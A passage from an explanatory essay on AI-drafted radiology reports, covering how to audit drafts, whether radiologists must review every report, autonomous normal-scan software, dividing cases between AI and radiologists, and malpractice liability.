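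Signed reports contain human errors too. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of its disagreements with human reviewers came from the reviewers' mistakes. Someone therefore needs to examine the disagreements before counting them as software errors.

After the software goes live, the easiest thing to track is how often radiologists change a draft, but this is hard to interpret. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with drafts from KARA-CXR. During the experiment, the share of drafts they approved unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. The researchers took this as a sign of growing confidence in the drafts and noted that it did not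 necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports.

A low edit rate can mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is checking them closely. In this invented example, two departments each review 1,000 drafts and correct the same number, not counting changes of style.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drafts with a significant error | 50 | 200 |
| Errors corrected | 40 | 40 |
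| Edit rate | 4% | 4% |
| Errors signed | 10 | 160 |

Two departments can have the same edit rate in their logs even if one corrects 80% of its flawed drafts and the other only 20%. The edit rate is the share of drafts that are flawed multiplied by the share of those that radiologists correct, and the log doesn't show either share.

Reading times give a partial warning of missed errors, especially if the hospital tracks them separately for drafts that report an abnormality and drafts that don't. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, the study of 18,680 chest X-rays mentioned earlier, radiologists sped up only when the AI found nothing. An omission is most likely to go unnoticed on those X-rays, so an unusually quick reading is a good reason to have someone look at the X-ray again.

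Usage logs can also mislead when radiologists use AI for only some cases. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some radiologists used the AI-supported viewer to read the examinations that AI had labelled normal, then switched to other software for the rest. A simple comparison of the two viewers would have favoured the AI because its cases were easier. A hospital that monitors drafting should likewise keep the drafts that radiologists discard, or its records will make the software look better than it is.

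To tell the two departments apart, radiologists who have seen neither the drafts nor the signed reports can read a random sample of scans again. If a new reading differs from the stored draft or the signed report, another radiologist decides which is right without knowing where each version came from. In a sample of 200 scans, this should find about 10 flawed drafts and 2 wrong signed reports from Department A, and about 40 flawed drafts and 32 wrong signed reports from Department B.

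Detecting smaller differences requires much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong signed reports from 2% to 4%, a hospital would need to reread about 1,140 scans from each period. At five minutes a scan, that would take a radiologist 95 hours per period, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements. The hospital can use those hours better by rereading a larger share of the scans with unedited drafts, very short reading times or no reported abnormality, then weighting the results to match its usual mix of patients. Every other type of report must still have some chance of being selected, because errors may occur where the hospital doesn't expect them.

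## Should a radiologist have to review every AI-drafted report?

Radiologists should have to review most AI-drafted reports, as long as "review" means reading the scan. The best candidates for an exception are chest X-rays and screening mammograms that software can classify as normal with very few misses. Two products already hold European certificates for reporting such images without a radiologist. Most of the disagreement is about how far to extend that exception and who should be responsible for mistakes made under it.

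### The argument for a mandatory rule

Defenders of a mandatory rule can set out their case like this:

1. AI drafts contain errors that matter to patients.
2. Evidence links and explanations do not reveal all of those errors.
3. A radiologist has the images, the patient's history and the training to find some of the rest.
4. A named person must answer for what the report states.

The four premises are meant to show that nobody should act on a draft until a radiologist has reviewed it. That conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that reviewing every draft does patients more good than anything else radiologists could do with the time. Objections about delay and loss of skill challenge that assumption, so they can succeed even if all four premises are true.

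### Do radiologists make fewer errors than the drafts?

AI drafts contain errors, but one objection to the first premise is that radiologists' own reports do too, and sometimes contain more. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested software that identifies normal chest X-rays, using images from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. AuntMinnie identifies the software as Oxipit's ChestLink. Three thoracic radiologists provided the reference readings. Of the X-rays they judged abnormal, the software flagged 99.1% for a radiologist, while the hospitals' own reports identified 72.3% as abnormal. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%.

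This comparison favours the software because a program can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every X-ray as suspicious. The software's high sensitivity came partly from flagging most X-rays, including 309 of the 429 normal ones.

In its second study, of 1,961 patients, the team made a fairer comparison by setting a commercial AI tool to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, 87.2%, and comparing the kinds of abnormality each missed. At that setting, the AI had critical misses in 2.2% of cases and the radiologists in 1.1%, according to HCPLive. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), lead author Louis Plesner suggests that the AI did worse because it doesn't take the patient's clinical situation into account, as radiologists do. He concludes that software reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist has to be more sensitive than a radiologist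 just to maintain the standard of care.

The objection therefore holds for one narrow task, on which software can be set to miss very little. It does not apply to draft CT reports, where most models made more serious errors than a template that listed everything as normal.

### Could other software check the drafts?

A second program that reads the image might catch a finding missing from the report, which links and explanations can't do. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024) tested this on reports that radiologists had already signed. The software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their reports and flagged 5,289 mismatches. A radiologist working for the vendor's service narrowed these to 47, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant misses, including 25 lung nodules and 6 pneumothoraces.

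This is a serious answer to the second premise. But radiologists had to sort through about 151 flags to find each confirmed miss, so the second program directed human review rather than replacing it. The study also can't show how many abnormalities both the software and the original radiologist missed.

### Does review find enough of the errors?

A radiologist capable of finding an error may not look for it. Sánchez points out that a clinician can meet a requirement for human oversight by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

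*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital data to study a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots it reported, but only 12% by the second year. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as closely. Some rejected half of the AI's positive results while others accepted nearly all of them, so their signatures evidently did not all reflect the same standard for accepting a result.

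Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, although mortality is an insensitive measure of missed clots. Radiologists' disagreements with the AI were also not always improvements. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported, both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

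Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, wants departments to track how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. She gives Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is right 95% of the time and a radiologist who accepts 99 of every 100 results. That radiologist accepts at least four wrong results in every 100, and Kottler's team would talk to the radiologist about it. Mosaic develops drafting software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that review can work. Even so, if some radiologists are only countersigning, a hospital has reason to measure review before considering whether to drop it.

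A more fundamental objection is that AI sometimes does better alone than with a person editing its output, as it did when residents and students worked from AI-filled templates. Sánchez describes a similar result from a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The physicians were not radiologists and had no scans to read. But newer models are much more capable than GPT-4, so this objection is likely to get stronger.

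Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School is its best-known advocate in radiology. He told Radiology Today that assisted reading often underperforms because radiologists sometimes defer too much to the AI and sometimes dismiss its correct findings. He co-founded the software company a2z Radiology AI.

Curtis Langlotz of Stanford replies, also in Knowable Magazine, that a worse reader can still catch some of a better reader's mistakes. He imagines an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules and a radiologist who finds 90%. If their misses were unrelated and the radiologist searched as carefully as usual, the radiologist would find 90% of the nodules the AI missed, and together they would find 99.5%. The real gain must be smaller. Faint nodules are hard for both, so their misses overlap, and mammography readers in Nottingham found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they could see its output.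 The third premise is only that radiologists find some errors, which is well supported. It is weakest for radiologists who almost always agree with the AI.

### Does a named person have to answer for the report?

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Rishi Seth responds that the main problem is responsibility. Without a radiologist, the hospital, the provider and the vendor could each dispute who was at fault, and vendors already disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. Both men have an interest in the outcome. Katz's hospitals pay radiologists' salaries, and Seth is a radiologist at Rad AI, which sells reporting software to radiology practices.

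A law could make the company or the hospital liable for unreviewed reports, so the fourth premise doesn't strictly require a radiologist. But accountability provides more than compensation. Before operating, a surgeon who doubts a sentence in the report needs to be able to ask someone who has seen the scan.

### Delay and loss of skill

Requiring a radiologist to review every report can harm patients by making them wait. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. For some of those patients, a draft within minutes would be more useful than a reviewed report a month later, even if the draft were more likely to be wrong. Where there is no radiologist, an unreviewed draft may be the only report a patient can get.

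However, a rule can require review without making every decision wait for it. Software can move urgent scans up the queue, or the patient's own doctor can act on a provisional result. Quicker results also don't always depend on freeing radiologists' time. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow* (2026) reports that fracture-detection software improved patient flow over five years at Norway's Vestre Viken hospitals, but that time saved in radiology was not the main benefit.

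Radiologists who mostly edit AI drafts may get worse at reading scans without them. Sánchez found only one study that measured such a loss directly, and it was in colonoscopy. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of this drop, and three months is too short to show a lasting loss.

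If radiologists do lose skill this way, mandatory review will slowly undermine the expertise it depends on. But taking normal scans away from them could also weaken their skills. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see mostly abnormal X-rays will become less sure of what normal looks like, and that trainees will never learn it properly. They suggest keeping a random share of normal X-rays in radiologists' worklists. Sánchez proposes regularly testing how well clinicians perform without AI. Both measures would be useful with or without mandatory review.

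### Software that reports normal scans alone

ChestLink is the clearest existing alternative to universal review. It issues reports for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and sends the rest to a radiologist. It received its European CE mark in March 2022. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that the imaging company Sectra now owns ChestLink and that it holds Class IIb certification for autonomous use. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, installed ChestLink for preventive check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Oxipit (2025) also announced a pilot at Vestre Viken, but the pilot seems to have no published results yet.

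In Britain, autonomous reporting is unlawful because the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign each report. Nash and colleagues, who work mainly at NHS hospitals and British universities, want regulators and professional bodies to agree on the conditions for making it lawful.

The table compares ChestLink with other software that has sorted normal chest X-rays. Some counts come from applying published percentages to the totals.

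| Study | X-rays | Cleared as normal | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | Share of abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First Danish study, ChestLink | 1,529 | 130 (8.5%) | 10 | 0.9% |
| Finnish study, ChestLink | 9,579 | About 1,700 (18%) | About 10 | 0.2% |
| Second Danish study, at 99% sensitivity | 1,961 | About 356 (18%) | About 12 | 1% |
| Five NHS hospital sites | 63,083 | 12,422 (20%) | 31 clinically significant | 3%, counting all abnormalities |
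| Moscow screening | 575,549 | 315,491 (55%) | 290 | 0.1% |
| Indian multi-site study | 1,012,851 | 1,010,825 (99.8%) | 1,011 | 33% |

The Finnish figures come from Oxipit's own account of a study of primary care patients. The NHS figures come from *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a study that ran Annalise CXR Enterprise in the background for a year without using its results. The paper gives the 31 misses as 0.05% of all the X-rays, but the more relevant figure for a patient whose X-ray the software cleared is 31 out of 12,422, or about 1 in 400. Most of the missed abnormalities were subtle or lay behind other structures. The team looked for misses where the software disagreed with the radiologist's report, so the count leaves out any abnormality that both overlooked.

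The Moscow and Indian rows come from *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of 11 studies by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026). In the Indian study, the software missed a third of the abnormalities. Only about 1 in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, which sounds better than the NHS result, but the rate was low because abnormalities were so rare in that population.

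The review concludes that such systems are ready for clinical practice. It was written by employees of Moscow's health department, which also produced the Moscow study, and that study's figures look odd. They include no false alarms among 260,058 X-rays that the software referred to radiologists, and they imply that 45% of people at preventive check-ups had an abnormal X-ray, although the review puts the usual range at 1% to 20%. Perhaps the study counted every referred X-ray as abnormal. The perfect specificity is probably wrong, though the number of misses may still be right.

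Developers can move the cut-off so that the tool clears more X-rays and reduces radiologists' workload, but it will then miss more abnormal ones. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results of the second Danish study at three settings. The tool correctly cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays at 99.9% sensitivity, 47.1% at 99%, and 52.7% at 98%. In that group of patients, lowering the sensitivity from 99% to 98% would clear about 41 more unremarkable X-rays but miss about 12 more abnormal ones, which seems hard for a hospital to justify.

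The saving is also limited. If software cleared 20% of the 330,000 delayed British X-rays, 264,000 would still be waiting, and the cleared ones would be among the quickest to read. Some patients also need follow-up after a normal report, and Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

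Breast screening got its first certificate of this kind in September 2026. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the Berlin company's software may report clearly normal screening mammograms, while every other mammogram still goes to at least one radiologist. The certificate does not cover women with symptoms. European programmes read each mammogram twice and about 97% are normal, according to Vara, so the potential saving is much larger than for hospital X-rays.

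In Vara's main published study, of 463,094 women in Germany, radiologists found more cancers with AI support than without it (6.7 per 1,000 women against 5.7). But the study tested radiologists who read with AI and chose when to use it, so it can't show what happens when nobody looks at a mammogram. No screening programme has to adopt the autonomous mode, and Vara does not expect any to do so immediately.

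Removing the radiologist also removes the usual way of discovering errors, which is to compare the software's output with a human report. Vara's monitoring system tracks cancer detection and recall rates at each site and returns the site to full radiologist reading if they move outside set limits. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random selection of the cleared X-rays. If the true miss rate were 1 in 400, a sample of 1,000 would contain two or three misses on average, so a doubling of the rate could easily go unnoticed.

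### Review by level of risk

A hospital can instead have a radiologist review every scan but vary how soon the review happens. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* (2026) describes a pilot at a public clinic in Singapore that began in January 2025. If the AI classifies a chest X-ray as normal, the primary care doctor can look at it and make decisions straight away, and a radiologist reports it by the following day. If the AI finds an abnormality, a radiologist reports it the same day. Doctors can override either route, for instance by asking for an early report when an X-ray the AI classified as normal worries them.

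This answers much of the objection about delay, because the patient doesn't have to wait for the radiologist but still gets the radiologist's reading. Within a day, the radiologist should find an abnormality that the AI missed, although the clinic then has to call the patient back. Radiologists still have to read every X-ray. The clinic takes only 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month, and a larger service with a month-long backlog could not promise a next-day report without more radiologists.

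The same idea could govern how closely a radiologist checks each draft. A full search of the scan makes most sense where drafts are least reliable or a missed finding would be most harmful, as with a CT scan of a patient with cancer. A follow-up X-ray of a healing wrist could get a shorter check. The level of review would have to depend on the type of examination and the reason for it. If it depended on the AI's output, an X-ray on which the AI missed a tumour would get the lightest review.

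### Dividing cases between AI and radiologists

Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued in a 2025 editorial that AI and radiologists should do separate jobs instead of reading the same scans together. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one version, in which AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest, depending on how complex and clear-cut each case is. This keeps radiologists from being swayed by AI output on the cases they read alone and from making good drafts worse on the cases AI handles alone.

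*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tests this kind of allocation on data from 159 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays. For each case, a program chooses between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. It scores the choice as follows:

score = 1 − |ρ − y| − c

Here ρ is the probability the reader assigns to an abnormality, y is 1 if the abnormality is present and 0 if not, and c is the cost of involving a radiologist, which is zero when the AI works alone. Suppose a patient has an abnormality, the AI gives it a probability of 0.80, and a radiologist with AI gives it 0.85. If c is zero for the assisted radiologist too, the radiologist scores higher, at 0.85 against 0.80. If c is 0.10, the assisted radiologist's score falls to 0.75 and the case should go to the AI.

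The result depends heavily on c, the weight given to a radiologist's time in units of diagnostic error. When c was zero, choosing case by case raised the score by only 0.025 compared with the best single option for all cases. As c rose, the program eventually assigned every case to the AI. The formula also treats a missed collapsed lung as no worse than a false alarm of the same size. A higher penalty for misses could send more cases back to radiologists.

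Any such division also requires sorting the cases before anyone has read them. If the AI does the sorting, it may classify a scan as simple and normal because it misses a tumour, so the cases it keeps could include its worst mistakes. Rajpurkar himself doesn't think general-purpose systems are ready to take over routine work. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, he calls for new ways to certify them, perhaps through independent bodies, and expects the debate to change once they can handle the same range of tasks as a senior resident.

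### Who is liable for an error in a signed draft?

The radiologist who signed the report is the most obvious target for a claim. Nash and colleagues note that instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the health professional responsible for every resulting decision. An older review of British and Irish law, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020), found courts reluctant to hold developers liable instead of clinicians. No established framework yet covers errors by autonomous software, where no clinician has made a decision.

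Radiologists can face claims whether they accept or reject an AI's suggestion. Sánchez explains that negligence usually means departing from customary care, and that there is no settled custom yet for using AI. A radiologist may be liable for a misdiagnosis after accepting a wrong suggestion, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites.

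Researchers have used mock jurors because there are so few real cases to study. Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 members of the public read malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives results for a case of bleeding in the brain. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case.

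| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---:|
| No mention of AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, with its false omission rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. Participants who learned this rate were reminded that the AI makes mistakes, and they judged the radiologist less harshly.

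Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 participants, which the same group published in March 2026. The AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist still missed it. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, although the outcome for the patient was the same. Participants seem to have given credit for a careful process, which gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists read scans before seeing the AI's result, even though doing so has only a modest effect on accuracy.

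Experts who assess malpractice may react similarly, and German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 248 German physicians and larger groups of American and German adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected AI advice on a chemotherapy dose. When the AI recommended standard care, German physicians rated accepting the advice 6.03 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 5.31. American adults gave ratings of 5.45 and 4.74. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings.

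These are all reactions to short written cases, without lawyers, competing witnesses or jury discussion. In the brain-bleed cases, the AI only flagged a scan. Jurors might judge a radiologist more severely for deleting a correct sentence from a draft, because that radiologist has clearly seen the finding. Still, the experiments suggest that a radiologist is at most risk when they disagree with AI and are wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror studies, warns that this discourages radiologists from overruling AI and leaves patients with unnecessary follow-up tests. Sánchez notes that nobody has yet tested whether AI leads to more defensive testing. If it does, mandatory review would partly fail in its purpose, which is to have a radiologist overrule the draft when it is wrong.

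### Audit trails and blame

Suppose an AI draft describes a small nodule in the left lung. The radiologist decides it is a blood vessel and deletes the sentence, and a year later the patient has cancer there. If the hospital has kept the draft, the patient's lawyer can show that the software reported the nodule and the radiologist deleted the finding. If the log also shows that the whole review took 12 seconds, the case becomes very difficult to defend.

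The same records could help the radiologist. They might show that the radiologist read the scan independently before the draft appeared, spent several minutes on the neighbouring slices, and noted that the spot seemed to continue as a tube. Sánchez supports recording such reasons, because a clinician should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting AI output beyond the fact that the software produced it. The hospital's data on how often the software mistakes vessels for nodules would also help, if jurors respond to such figures as Bernstein's participants did.

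If the draft had never mentioned the nodule, the trail would show that the AI missed it too, but not whether the radiologist had searched the left lung. Mock jurors were slightly more lenient when the AI had also missed the finding. A signature and a complete log can therefore give more protection to a radiologist who relied on the draft than to one who overruled it for a sensible reason.

Radiologists also have reason to fear being blamed for a system they can't control. They may not have chosen the software, its cut-offs, the date of its last update or the number of drafts they must sign in a shift. They also see its errors one patient at a time. Sánchez describes a sepsis-warning model that hundreds of American hospitals used before an independent test found that it missed two-thirds of cases. No individual doctor could have noticed that from the alerts on their own patients.

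A fairer arrangement would divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the error. The radiologist would be responsible for reading the scan and the judgment recorded in the report. The hospital would be responsible for the time it allows and for monitoring the software, and the company for errors beyond the rates it has disclosed. Audit trails could support this if they also recorded software versions, known error rates and workload. Without that information, a court would see the radiologist's edits but little about the conditions in which the radiologist made them.
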